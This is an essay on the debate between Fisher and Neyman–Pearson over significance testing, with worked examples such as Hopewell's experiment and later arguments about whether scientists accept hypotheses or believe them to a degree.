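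Fisher's chapter on the tea experiment has an answer to the point about reverses. The hypothesis that the lady can't tell the difference is exact, so it gives every result a definite probability. The hypothesis that she can tell the difference to some extent is too inexact to serve as a null hypothesis. One could test the exact hypothesis that she is never wrong, but while a single mistake would disprove it, no finite number of successes would prove it.

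This explains why a test can't treat the two hypotheses alike, but Fisher's letter still used two standards. No test can show that a null hypothesis is certainly true, but a p-value of 1/70 doesn't show that one is certainly false either. If a null hypothesis can be tentatively rejected, Fisher needed a further reason why it can't be tentatively accepted. One good reason is that a weak experiment will usually fail to reject a false hypothesis, but to find out how weak a given experiment is, someone has to calculate how often it would lead to false acceptance.

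Fisher said that this could not be done. In 1955 he called such errors "incalculable" from the null hypothesis alone, since their frequency depends on how closely the rival hypotheses resemble it. The varying power of Hopewell's test showed this dependence. Neyman agreed that the null hypothesis alone was not enough, and replied that this was why a problem must also specify the alternatives. He thought that scientists have at least a rough idea of these when they design an experiment. They can then use the error rates to find the best test, compare tests, and decide whether a failure to reject the null hypothesis confirms it at all.

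Fisher cared a good deal about missing real effects. He called an experiment more "sensitive" if it could detect a weaker ability, and he noted that with twelve cups the lady could confuse one pair and still get a significant result (37 chances in 924 by guessing, or 4%). He also considered letting a coin decide how to make each cup, in which case seven right out of eight is significant. If we suppose that the lady gets each cup right 80% of the time, she will reach that score only about half the time. With sixteen cups she would need twelve right, and would succeed about 80% of the time. Fisher's account lacked only the supposition about her ability. According to Lehmann, he accepted the importance of power but denied that anyone could assess it quantitatively.

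### The 5% line

In his 1956 book, Fisher attacked rejecting hypotheses at a fixed significance level. He called the calculation of how often this practice would mislead someone "absurdly academic", because "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" that he applies every year and in all circumstances. Fisher said that a scientist instead considers each case in the light of his evidence and ideas.

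For thirty years, though, Fisher had been recommending what looked much like a fixed significance level. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes his 1926 advice to take 5% as the standard and "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach that level". In the tea chapter he called 5% "usual and convenient", and warned that an experimenter who followed the convention would waste his time with only six cups, since guessing would give a perfect score once in 20 trials.

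Fisher meant the line mainly as a filter. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* suggests that he could use a lenient one in agriculture because other people would soon try out any promising innovation and drop it if it failed. He did not think that one significant result established anything, since a one-in-a-million event, he wrote, will happen about as often as it should, however surprised we are that it happened to us. In his view, a scientist has demonstrated a phenomenon only when he knows how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result. Hopewell's experiment could not meet this standard, which requires high power, although Fisher would not have used that term.

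Fisher's printed tables had more influence than these qualifications. Earlier tables had given the distributions themselves, from which a reader could work out a p-value. In his 1925 textbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher instead printed the values that a test statistic must reach at a few chosen levels. A reader with Hopewell's z of 1.70 could see that it fell between the entries for 10% and 5%, but not that the p-value was 0.089. Lehmann quotes Fisher's explanation that in practice we do not want the exact figure. We want to know whether the result is open to suspicion, and we "shall not often be astray" with a conventional line at 0.05. Karl Pearson thought it very unwise to print only the values for 1% and 5%, because the point at which a fit becomes bad depends on the problem. (Lehmann also mentions an argument that similar conventions were in place before Fisher.)

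The tables also helped to produce Neyman and Pearson's theory, which Fisher came to dislike. Egon Pearson wrote to Neyman in 1978 that without them the idea of controlling the first kind of error, and Neyman's idea of following a rule of behaviour, "would not have come so readily". Yet Neyman and Pearson had left the choice of level to the investigator, and Fisher's later view on this was closer to theirs than to that of his own textbook.

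After rereading Fisher, Savage (1976) concluded in *On Rereading R. A. Fisher* that Fisher's views had developed steadily and coherently, although quarrels had sometimes distorted how he presented them. Savage had long suspected that Fisher adopted some of his major views simply to avoid agreeing with people. His conclusion gives some reason to doubt that Fisher changed his mind about 5% because his opponents had taken it up. A scientist can use a fixed level to decide which results to ignore and still judge the rest carefully. It would be harder to reconcile "ignore entirely" with giving one's mind to each particular case.

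### The exchange of 1955 to 1957

In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) accused mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences of mistaking tests of significance for acceptance procedures. An acceptance procedure is a factory's rule for passing or refusing batches of goods, like the one for Birnbaum's lamps. A factory inspects one batch after another, so the long run of repeated inspections is real. In science, Fisher argued, the statistician imagines the population of repeated experiments, and a test is meant to help a research worker understand his material. He compared his opponents to Russians who expect pure science to serve a five-year plan, and said Americans were also apt to confuse drawing correct conclusions with "speeding production, or saving money".

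Pearson replied the same year, denying that Russian ideas had come to Britain. He said his own ideas had begun to form while he sat on a gate looking at an experimental plot of blackcurrants, and that he and Neyman had noticed the resemblance to acceptance sampling only after working out the main parts of their theory. He conceded that "acceptance" and "rejection" were perhaps unfortunate words, but said that he and Neyman had never meant the final acceptance or rejection of a scientific hypothesis, and had agreed with Fisher from the start that in science a test is "a means of learning".

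Mayo takes this reply as part of her evidence that Pearson rejected the philosophy that bears his name. She also cites his 1947 account of how to construct a test. The tester first lists the results that could occur, then orders them so that each step along the order makes us more inclined to reject the hypothesis in favour of alternatives further from it, and finally calculates how often results beyond each point would occur if the hypothesis were true. Textbooks usually start by fixing the error rate, which makes it easy to forget the second step, where the tester has to think about which results count as evidence against the hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson had the same outlook in a joint paper of 1928, where they doubted that a significance level of 0.03 or 0.06 instead of 0.05 would ever change anyone's judgement. A note by Neyman at the end shows that Pearson did most of the work on the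 paper.

Mayo makes a convincing case about Pearson, but Fisher's charge still applies to Neyman, who did hold that every serious piece of research is a basis for choosing between actions.

Neyman defended himself by saying that Fisher did the same thing without admitting it. One of his examples in 1956 was the factorial experiment, which Fisher had invented. In such an experiment, a farmer might try nitrogen and phosphate on the same field, separately and together. The two interact if the effect of one depends on the amount of the other. Fisher and his colleagues tested for an interaction and, if they found nothing significant, reported the average effect of each fertiliser as if there were no interaction. Yet they also said that negligible interactions were rather rare, and in their early trials they repeated each treatment at most three times. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with only three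 repetitions this practice could give seriously misleading results far more often than the significance level would suggest. According to Neyman, Fisher was committing what he himself had called a well-known fallacy, treating a non-significant result as establishing the null hypothesis.

### Mice and shrimps

In 1957 Neyman took two more cases from *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*.

The first concerns mice that a geneticist had crossed in four ways. The offspring were black or brown, and either plain or piebald, so there were four types in each of four series. Simple Mendelian inheritance predicts fixed ratios, but the observed ratios could differ from these if some types survived better than others. Fisher reasoned that if this were the only disturbance, the four types should still appear in the same proportions in every series. He tested this with chi-squared, a statistic that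 adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It came to 21.832, with 9 degrees of freedom (the number of counts in the table that are free to vary once the totals are fixed). Fisher noted that P was less than 0.01 "and therefore the departures from proportionality are not fortuitous", and traced them to an unusual number of brown piebalds in one series.

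Neyman objected to Fisher's "therefore", since a small P does not entail that the null hypothesis is false. Fisher had decided to behave as if the departures were real, and Neyman thought this decision was automatic because Fisher added that it made no practical difference whether P was 0.01 or 0.000001. The result only just reached the 1% cut-off, which is 21.67 for 9 degrees of freedom, and its p-value is about 0.0094.

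(Neyman presumed that Fisher was now adopting the hypothesis that some types survived better than others. This looks like a slip. On Fisher's reasoning, differences in survival alone would have left the proportions equal, so the test counted against them as the whole explanation.)

Fisher could accept most of this. He never thought a p-value *entailed* anything, and "not fortuitous" may only be a short way of saying that the evidence was strong. But then the difference between 0.0094 and 0.000001 should matter to him, because he took the p-value to measure the grounds for disbelief.

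The second case is harder to defend. Fisher had counts of black and red eyes in 33 families of *Gammarus*, a small shrimp-like crustacean. The totals were 2,565 black and 772 red, which is not the 3 to 1 ratio that simple inheritance predicts. He wanted to know whether all the families shared the same ratio or a few of them caused the discrepancy. Chi-squared was 35.620 with 32 degrees of freedom. His table didn't go up to 32 degrees of freedom, so he used an approximation. The square root of twice chi-squared is 8.44, and the square root of one less than twice the degrees of freedom is 7.94. The difference of 0.50 is only half a standard error, and the p-value is about 0.3. Fisher concluded that "effectively all the families agree and confirm each other".

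Here Fisher accepted the null hypothesis, although he said that tests never justify doing so. Before accepting it, Neyman wanted to know how serious it would be to treat the families as alike if they differed, and how often the test would miss a difference large enough to matter. If it would often miss such a difference, the right conclusion was that the experiment was too small to settle the question.

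A rough calculation, which treats the families as equal in size, gives an estimate of the second answer. Suppose the true proportion of red eyes varies from family to family around an average of 23%. A test at the 5% level will miss this variation about one time in six if its standard deviation is 4 percentage points, and about three times in four if it is 2 points. So Fisher had fairly good grounds for ruling out large differences between the families, but poor grounds for ruling out small ones. He could not have drawn this distinction from the p-value, because the distinction depends on the error rate he called incalculable.

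### One theory or two

Lehmann, who had spent much of his career developing the Neyman–Pearson theory, argued that the two approaches looked more incompatible than they are because the dispute had been so fierce. He thought a statistician could combine them in practice. Fixed levels had been useful when detailed tables were scarce, but now anyone can report the exact p-value and, when someone needs a decision, also say whether the result is significant at a stated level. Fisher often did this himself. A combined theory should also include Neyman and Pearson's concept of power and Fisher's conditioning, which means calculating probabilities only over experiments that resemble the actual one in relevant respects.

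For Hopewell, this would mean reporting a difference of 8.5 points, a two-sided p-value of 0.089, and a power of 0.52 against f = 10 at the 5% level. Fisher could read the p-value as weak evidence against f = 0, and Neyman could apply the rule he had chosen beforehand.

In the version of the experiment where a coin toss decides whether Hopewell gets many subjects or few, the Neyman–Pearson lemma required a stricter test for the large study than for the small one. Fisher would have insisted on conditioning, which means calculating the significance level for the study Hopewell actually ran. He considered a probability statement legitimate only if nobody could recognise a subset of cases with a different proportion, and the small studies are plainly such a subset. In a similar case he complained that the verdict had come from "the throw of a coin" and not from the evidence of the sample.

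Lehmann answered that the statistician must choose a frame of reference before calculating power or significance levels. The frame of reference is the real or imagined series of experiments that gives the probabilities their meaning. A manufacturer who cares about total errors might include both outcomes of the coin toss, while a scientist interpreting one study would include only the outcome that occurred. Lehmann admitted that there were no clear general principles for making this choice, and called their absence a fundamental gap in the theory.

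The gap affects ordinary data as well. Pearson calculated two p-values for the naval shells, 0.052 and 0.025, using different frames of reference. The first considers only trials in which exactly seven of the twenty shells fail, as happened in the actual trial, while the second lets the number of failures vary. Fisher used the first method for the criminal twins.

Lehmann's compromise leaves two other disagreements unresolved. One is whether a test needs an alternative hypothesis. Neyman held that there could be no purely probabilistic theory of tests without one, because many results are improbable under the null hypothesis, and it alone doesn't determine which of them should count against it. Fisher left that choice to the experimenter's knowledge of the subject. Neyman seems right about the theory, as the example of the lady who gets every cup wrong illustrates. But scientists often suspect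 that a model is wrong before they have an alternative to it, and a test that required one would be less useful to them.

The other is about what Hopewell learns from his p-value. Fisher would say that it gives him a little reason to doubt f = 0. Neyman would say that it determines what he should do under a rule he has adopted, but not what he should believe. Reporting the p-value alongside the power gives both men the numbers they want, but it doesn't settle whether 0.089 measures evidence.

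## Does a scientist accept hypotheses or believe them to a degree?

By 1960 psychologists were rejecting and accepting null hypotheses so routinely that Rozeboom compared the practice to a religious conviction. He thought it misrepresented the purpose of experiments. He argued that an experiment should change how strongly a scientist believes a hypothesis, and that it seldom justifies complete acceptance or rejection. Hopewell, the student in his example, starts to suspect this while writing up his dissertation.

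### Hopewell's second thoughts

In Rozeboom's version of the story, the standard error of 5 is an estimate with 20 degrees of freedom, so the 5% cut-offs are about 2.09 standard errors, or 10.45 points, on either side of zero. Hopewell's result of 8.5 points is only 1.70 standard errors from zero (two-sided p = 0.105), so he accepts f = 0 and prepares to report that his experiment supports the prevailing theory.

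Then he begins to worry. If the prevailing theory is right, only about one experiment in ten would give a result this far from zero, so it is odd to cite the result in the theory's favour. He also notices that he could have tested the rival theory's prediction, f = 10, instead. He would have accepted that hypothesis for any difference between −0.45 and 20.45 points, and if f is 10, about three experiments in four would give a result at least as far from 10 as his. If he had sided with the rival theory from the start, he could have used the same data and reasoning to support it, with a higher p-value.

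The cut-offs bother him too. The test gives the same result for a difference of 1.70 standard errors as for one of −1.70, but a different result for 2.10. Suppose again that he knows the standard error is 5, so that these differences are 8.5, −8.5 and 10.5 points. A difference of 8.5 points is 4 times as probable if f = 10 as if f = 0, and a difference of 10.5 points is 9 times as probable. Both favour f = 10, whereas a difference of −8.5 points is about 220 times as probable if f = 0 as if f = 10.

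Hopewell's last worry is that he would have rejected f = 0 if he had chosen a 10% level, so that his verdict depends on how much risk he happens to tolerate. (Rozeboom made a small slip here. With 20 degrees of freedom the 10% cut-off is 1.725, and Hopewell would still have accepted f = 0. He would have rejected it if he had known the standard error, because the cut-off would then be 1.645.)

### Belief and choice

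Rozeboom's most basic objection is that nobody can decide to believe a hypothesis. If Hopewell is rational, the evidence determines how strongly he believes that f = 0, which can be anywhere between certainty and complete disbelief.

Rozeboom illustrated this with a gambler and a racehorse called War Biscuit, which has won all 16 of its races. The gambler should be confident that it will win again, but not certain. If he had to be certain either that a horse would win or that it would lose, he would soon be poor. Suppose a horse has an 80% chance of winning and a bookmaker offers $1 profit on a $10 stake. A gambler who is sure the horse will win will take the bet, and will lose an average of $1.20 on each such bet.

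This is convincing as an account of belief, and Neyman did not want to dictate belief, which he thought too personal for any formula to regulate. But people also accept things voluntarily. An engineer can choose to use a figure for the strength of a steel beam while thinking that the true figure is probably a little different. Rozeboom's objection works against anyone who treats the outcome of a test as a belief. To rule out accepting and rejecting hypotheses altogether, he also needs to show that scientists have no use for the engineer's kind of acceptance, which philosophers had been arguing about since the early 1950s.

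### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, took it as obvious that scientists accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments when they assess evidence, as well as when they choose what to study, a conclusion that many of them disliked.

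Rudner thought the same was true of significance levels, since choosing a critical region means choosing a risk. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked this. C. West Churchman had published a similar argument in 1948, and Carl Hempel later called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", as Henschen explains in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*.

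In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require judging how serious a mistake would be. But he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because no single decision to accept one can suit everyone who might rely on it.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose a bad batch would harm the child 1,000 times as much as a good batch would help, and the monkey 20 times as much. To do more good than harm on average, the doctor needs a probability above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, that the batch is safe. The vet needs only a probability above 20/21, or about 95%. If the probability is 99%, the vet should go ahead and the doctor should not. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis that the batch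 is safe would mislead the doctor, and one who rejects it would mislead the vet, but reporting the 99% probability lets each of them make the right decision.

Always using the strictest standard would not solve the problem, since it would be too demanding for everyone with less at stake. The difficulty is greatest for scientific laws, because people will rely on them for purposes that nobody can list in advance.

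Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis is 99% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 99%, and so still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that it is not the scientist's business to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities.

Jeffrey seems right that having a degree of belief does not logically require accepting a hypothesis. I can be 80% confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about my own confidence. But Rudner's point is stronger when a scientist has to report a number. To write "99%", the vaccine tester must settle on a model and trust the record of which vials she sampled. She can treat these as uncertain too, but her calculation must still take something as given. Rozeboom raised the same problem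 when he asked whether the theory of probability could handle evidence that is itself only probable. Jeffrey later proposed a rule for such cases. If Hopewell is 90% sure that his scores are sound, he takes the probability of f = 10 if they are sound and its probability if they are not, and averages the two with weights of 90% and 10%, though he still has to take the 90% as given.

Jeffrey acknowledged the other difficulties. His proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and he did not think one existed. Scientists would find even a satisfactory theory hard to apply. The proposal also doesn't look much like science as we know it. A textbook on electrodynamics lists Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities. Jeffrey allowed that these difficulties might defeat his view, but he denied that they could save Rudner's.

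### Accepting a hypothesis in order to know something

Isaac Levi, in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), rejected both Rudner's conclusion and Jeffrey's way of avoiding it. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, quotes Levi's remark that giving up acceptance to save the neutrality of science was "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Levi argued that a person can accept a hypothesis as an answer to a question, without any practical objective. The minimum probability for acceptance might then come from rules of inference that scientists share, and the investigator's moral views need not affect it.

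Even someone who only wants knowledge has to balance avoiding error against getting informative answers. An inquirer who cared only about avoiding error would never accept anything uncertain, so she must also decide how much risk of error to take for an informative answer. Hopewell might take a certain risk to say that f is above 0, and a larger one to say that it is between 8 and 12. He is making a value judgment, but not an ethical one. Levi's early article left open whether the shared rules would set the same minimum for every investigator.

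Audi defends the separation using Rudner's own drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, think the evidence barely justifies accepting this, and refuse to support the drug's general use until it has been tested further. Audi writes, "One may embrace before one is ready to trust." If the scientist had to choose in a life-or-death emergency, she would presumably take the drug herself.

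The distinction between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it is sound, but it supports much of what Jeffrey wanted. A doctor who reads only that scientists have accepted the drug as non-toxic cannot tell that they would not yet prescribe it, so the scientists also need to publish how strong the evidence is. The wider argument about values continues. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* (2025) discusses the position that values help determine whether there is enough evidence but can never count as evidence themselves.

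### The lottery paradox

Levi's talk of a minimum probability suggests that we should accept a hypothesis whenever its probability is high enough. Audi describes how this rule can lead us to accept contradictory statements. Suppose the minimum is 0.999 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so we accept that each one will lose. Together, these statements imply that no ticket will win, but we also accept that one will. Raising the minimum doesn't help, because we can always imagine a larger lottery.

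Jeffrey's scientist doesn't have this problem. She gives each ticket a 0.1% chance of winning, and the 1,000 chances add up to 100%. Anyone who wants to keep acceptance has two obvious ways to avoid the problem. One is to require something more than high probability. Audi mentions Mark Kaplan's proposal that accepting a hypothesis means being prepared to defend it if one's aim were to defend the truth. The other is to stop assuming that we may combine everything we accept into one long statement and accept that too.

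Scientists already seem to believe their findings to a degree rather than accept them outright. If a handbook lists 1,000 independent findings, each with a 99% chance of being true, about 10 of them are probably false, and the chance that all of them are true is roughly 1 in 23,000. A sensible reader will still rely on any one finding while expecting the book to contain mistakes.

The paradox shows that high probability is not enough for acceptance, at least if we want to combine what we accept, but it does not show that scientists should accept nothing.

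Neyman–Pearson tests don't calculate the probability of a hypothesis, so the paradox doesn't apply to them directly, but Hopewell faces a simpler version of it. He can accept f = 0 with one test and f = 10 with another, although they can't both be true. If accepting a hypothesis means believing it, he then has contradictory beliefs. This contradiction involves only two hypotheses, and he hasn't shown that either is probable.

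### Claims for other people to test

The statistician John Tukey gave acceptance a purpose that depends on neither belief nor immediate action. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) summarises a dinner talk that Tukey gave in 1955 and published in 1960. Tukey worried that decision theory would take over all of statistics, and wanted to keep a place for what he called conclusions.

For Tukey, to make a decision is to "decide to act for the present as if" something were so. People can do this with very little evidence, and can even act as if two incompatible things were true. Lakens gives the example of someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case he dies tomorrow. A conclusion, by contrast, is a statement that scientists add to their shared knowledge and keep "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary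 arises". They reach it without considering the consequences of a particular action, and use it to narrow down the hypotheses still worth working on. Because others will build on it, both error rates have to be low.

By this standard, Hopewell has no conclusion to report. The difference he found is too small for him to conclude that the manipulation works. He can't conclude that it does nothing either, because his test would miss an effect of 10 points nearly half the time. He can still make a decision, perhaps to run a larger experiment.

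Tukey wanted conclusions mainly for a sociological reason. Scientists are too numerous and scattered to meet in one room and agree on what to do, as the early members of the Royal Society more or less could. They therefore need short statements to pass on to each other, and Tukey thought that replacing these would mean reorganising the whole of science.

Tunç, Tunç and Lakens (2023), in *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims*, add an argument from the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute bold theories. A statistical hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't strictly rule out any result. If f is 0, a difference of 50 points is extremely improbable but still possible. Researchers therefore need a rule, fixed in advance, for when they will treat a result as contradicting the hypothesis. A Neyman–Pearson test can supply one.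 It turns the data into a statement that researchers tentatively accept as fact and can then use as evidence for or against a theory. Because the statement is definite, their colleagues can also challenge it.

The practical half of this argument is stronger. If Hopewell announces that the manipulation raises learning, a sceptic knows what to try to disprove. If he instead reports a likelihood ratio of 4, a sceptic can check his arithmetic and methods, but another experiment with a ratio of 1 would not contradict him.

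The argument about refutation is weaker, since evidence can make a theory less credible without contradicting it, and scientists often keep theories that accepted facts do contradict. In another post, Lakens repeats an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos: when Newton's *Principia* first appeared, it could not explain the motion of the moon. Rubin (2025), in *The replication crisis is less of a “crisis” in Lakatos’ philosophy*, describes a simple form of this approach, naive methodological falsificationism, as problematic. Critics can still find a recorded claim useful if it doesn't refute a theory.

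Tukey's distinction between conclusions and decisions is also hard to apply. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found it clear enough as a description but not as a guide to method. Lakens likes it more, but admits that researchers often build on earlier findings whose error rates were not low. In those cases they are deciding that an effect is worth pursuing, even if the literature calls it a conclusion.

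Someone still has to decide how low the error rates should be. Recording too many false claims wastes researchers' time, but a field that insists on near certainty will record very little. Rudner was right that this decision involves weighing how bad mistakes would be. But the consequences here are those for research in general, so a field can settle on a policy without asking each experimenter to judge whom each claim might harm. If the result of a drug trial will clearly affect who is harmed, that policy may not be strict enough, and Rudner's original argument applies in full.

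### Costs and probabilities

Rozeboom anticipated the reply that accepting a hypothesis only means acting as though it were true. He answered that scientists make many decisions, such as whether to publish, but that science is a body of more or less probable knowledge, not a collection of decisions. He added that a significance test is a poor way to make decisions anyway, because a good decision depends on how probable the hypothesis is and how good or bad each outcome would be. The usual test leaves out the value of the outcomes and barely takes the probability into account.

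This criticism is fair when applied to people who use the 5% level for everything, but it goes too far when applied to Neyman and Pearson. They told investigators to weigh the two errors, and Wald's theory assigns a number to each loss. Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, described a literal Neyman–Pearson test as a decision procedure in which losses and prior knowledge "enter implicitly".

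In 2019 Andrew Gelman and four colleagues recommended that researchers abandon statistical significance and base practical decisions on costs and benefits. Lakens (2024) replied in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05* that their proposal would still lead to yes-or-no decisions based on a p-value or some comparable cut-off.

Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, answered with an example. A company can adopt an innovation that costs $10,000. Before any study, it expects the benefit to follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. It then runs an experiment that estimates the benefit with a standard error of s. Bayes' rule pulls the estimate towards zero, and pulls it further when the experiment is less precise. The company should adopt the innovation if what remains is more than the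 cost, which happens when

estimate > 10,000 × (1 + (s / 100,000)²)

With a standard error of $10,000, the estimate has to exceed $10,100. With a standard error of $100,000, it has to exceed $20,000.

We can convert these cut-offs into standard errors, as a significance test would.

| Standard error | Adopt if the estimate exceeds | Cut-off in standard errors | One-sided p-value at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
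| $2,000 | $10,004 | 5.0 | 0.0000003 |
| $10,000 | $10,100 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

No fixed significance level matches the cut-offs in all three rows. In the first row, an estimated benefit of $5,000 would be highly significant, but the company would be foolish to pay $10,000 for it. In the last, an estimate of $25,000 would be far from significant, but adopting the innovation would be a good bet. Lakens is right that one can calculate a p-value for the cut-off in any one study, but that p-value changes from study to study, so Gelman is right that the rule is not a significance test.

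Gelman also showed that the two approaches agree if the company treats all possible benefits as equally plausible beforehand and cares only about correctly judging whether the benefit is above zero, not about its size. If wrongly adopting the innovation is then 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the company should adopt it when the probability of a benefit is above 95%, which is the same as using a one-sided 5% test. But such a company would value a gain of 50 cents as much as a gain of a billion dollars.

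So Rozeboom was right about practical decisions, but researchers often don't have the numbers such a calculation needs. Lakens says that they cannot quantify the costs and benefits of their studies, least of all in theoretical research, and that none of the authors who recommend decision theory explains how to. He is equally doubtful that researchers can know the probability of the null hypothesis given the data. When a group of journal editors said that researchers need to know this probability, he replied that "only God knows" it, as quoted in Error Statistics' *D Lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors* (2022).

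Cox suggested avoiding some of this by first establishing what the data alone show. Nobody should act without also considering prior knowledge and the consequences of mistakes, but people disagree about both, and what the data show is a more objective matter. Sometimes the data will be so weak that they make no difference, or so strong that only people with extreme opinions remain in doubt. Hopewell can report his difference and its standard error without knowing what a school would pay for 10 points of learning. On this account he doesn't need to accept or reject a hypothesis, but he doesn't need to give the probability of f = 0 either. Rozeboom thought that a proper method of inference should at least move towards giving that probability.

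### The jump at the cut-off

Rozeboom also objected that the verdict changes suddenly, and at an arbitrary point. If Hopewell had found a difference just below the cut-off, a tiny increase would have turned support for the prevailing theory into evidence against it. Nothing in the method justifies putting the cut-off at 5% rather than 4% or 6%.

Any rule that turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no must have a cutoff. People don't become wise overnight at 18, but a country needs a voting age, and it matters more that everyone knows the cutoff than that it is in exactly the right place. Tunç and colleagues speculate that the widespread use of the 5% level may have helped researchers to criticise each other's claims. A common cutoff also prevents a researcher from switching to 10% after seeing a p-value of 0.08.

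This is a reason to have a threshold for making claims, but not to treat results just above and just below it as different kinds of evidence. The sharp cutoff does the most harm when a researcher reports only whether a result passed, because readers cannot tell a result that narrowly missed the threshold from one that fell far short of it.

Gelman sees no need to accept or reject scientific hypotheses, even in pure research, and would like researchers to report estimates with their uncertainty. He recognises that there are reasonable arguments for significance tests, since they are a standard method, which makes results easier to compare, and a Bayesian analysis gives a researcher many more settings to adjust, or to cheat with. He also admits that he does something rather like a significance test when he checks whether his own models fit the data, though without a cut-off. In a comment on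 his post, Mayo asked how anyone could call a result inconclusive without some threshold. She has a point, but the threshold can be rough, and researchers can disagree about where it lies without disagreeing about the data.

The question is still open in clinical research. In August 2026, the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026) released slides about "dichotomania" and what still needs to change ten years after the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values.

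### The favoured hypothesis

In a significance test, the analyst keeps the null hypothesis unless the data are clearly against it. Rozeboom compared this to a court with a double standard, which presumes one hypothesis innocent until proved guilty and all its rivals guilty until it has no choice but to acquit them. In Hopewell's department, f = 0 gets this protection because most psychologists there believe the prevailing theory.

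The protection matters most when the experiment is weak. With a known standard error of 5, Hopewell's test accepts f = 0 for differences between −9.8 and 9.8, and a test of the rival prediction accepts f = 10 for differences between 0.2 and 19.8. The two ranges overlap from 0.2 to 9.8. Whichever theory is true, the result has a 46% chance of falling in the overlap, where supporters of each can say that a test has accepted their theory. If Hopewell had four times as many subjects, his standard error would be 2.5 and the ranges would not overlap.

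The mathematics doesn't require Hopewell to protect the more popular theory. He could protect the one that would be worse to reject by mistake, and explain why. He could also avoid giving f = 0 a special position. The blog Replication Index describes an interpretation by Lyle Jones and Tukey in which the usual two-sided test is two tests, one of the hypothesis that f is zero or less and one of the hypothesis that it is zero or more. If Hopewell rejects the first, he can say that the manipulation helps, and if he rejects the second, he can say that it harms. If he rejects neither, as happened here, he has not yet established the direction of the effect, and he does not accept any theory by default.

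Rozeboom's preferred alternative, Bayesian analysis, also treats hypotheses unequally, because some start with a much higher prior probability than others. The difference is that the analyst has to state these probabilities, so a reader who disagrees can replace them.

### A single experiment

Rozeboom asked who "has ever given up a hypothesis just because one experiment" came out against it. If scientists accepted or rejected a hypothesis on the result of a single test, he argued, nobody would repeat an experiment, since the first one would have settled the matter. Scientists do repeat experiments, and he took this as a sign that they don't use the method they claim to use.

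None of the method's founders thought that one test should settle a scientific question. Fisher wanted an experiment that would rarely fail when repeated, and Egon Pearson denied ever meaning that the acceptance of a hypothesis was final. Tukey's conclusions and the claims that Tunç and colleagues defend are also provisional, and scientists would overturn one by repeating the experiment. Rozeboom's observation counts against any psychologists who took their verdicts as final, and it fits the idea of a provisional claim quite well.

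Rozeboom wrote that no scientist in his right mind would see an appreciable difference between one-sided p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. In Hopewell's experiment these correspond to likelihood ratios of 4.5 and 3.0 in favour of f = 10, which is indeed a small difference. But Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, in *Comparing researchers’ degree of dichotomous thinking*, found that some researchers' confidence does fall abruptly at the conventional cut-off. The sudden jump at the cut-off is therefore a more serious problem than Rozeboom supposed.

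### What Rozeboom would have Hopewell report

Rozeboom wanted the basic report to be a confidence interval, which is usually the set of values of f that a test at a given level would not reject. For Hopewell, the 95% interval runs from −1.95 to 18.95 points. Rozeboom also wanted the exact p-value for each theory of interest, which is 0.105 for f = 0 and 0.77 for f = 10, and preferably the probability density of the result under each theory. A reader could then take the ratio of the two densities, which is about 4 in favour of f = 10, and combine it with her prior opinion of how plausible the theories were. Rozeboom thought that statistical methods could not yet take a researcher further than this, and that readers would have to use their own judgment for the rest.

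He saw a logical advantage in intervals, but it is partly an illusion. A researcher can report a 90% interval and a 95% interval together without contradiction, while one who reports tests at the 10% and 5% levels may have to both reject and accept the same hypothesis. If the standard error is known to be 5, Hopewell's 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 16.7 and excludes zero, while his 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 18.3 and includes it. The two tests give exactly the same information, and they conflict only if someone treats their results as beliefs.

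Reporting intervals does not eliminate yes-or-no claims either. Lakens read all 43 articles in a 2019 special issue of a statistics journal on moving beyond p < 0.05, and found that most offered no alternative to it. The most common recommendation was to keep making yes-or-no claims but to test against a range of values instead of exactly zero. Two advocates of intervals, Robert Calin-Jageman and Geoff Cumming, imagine a drug that improves outcomes by 10%, with an interval from 2% to 18%. If approval requires an improvement of at least 1%, they say, the drug passes. Lakens points out that comparing the interval with that minimum is a test.

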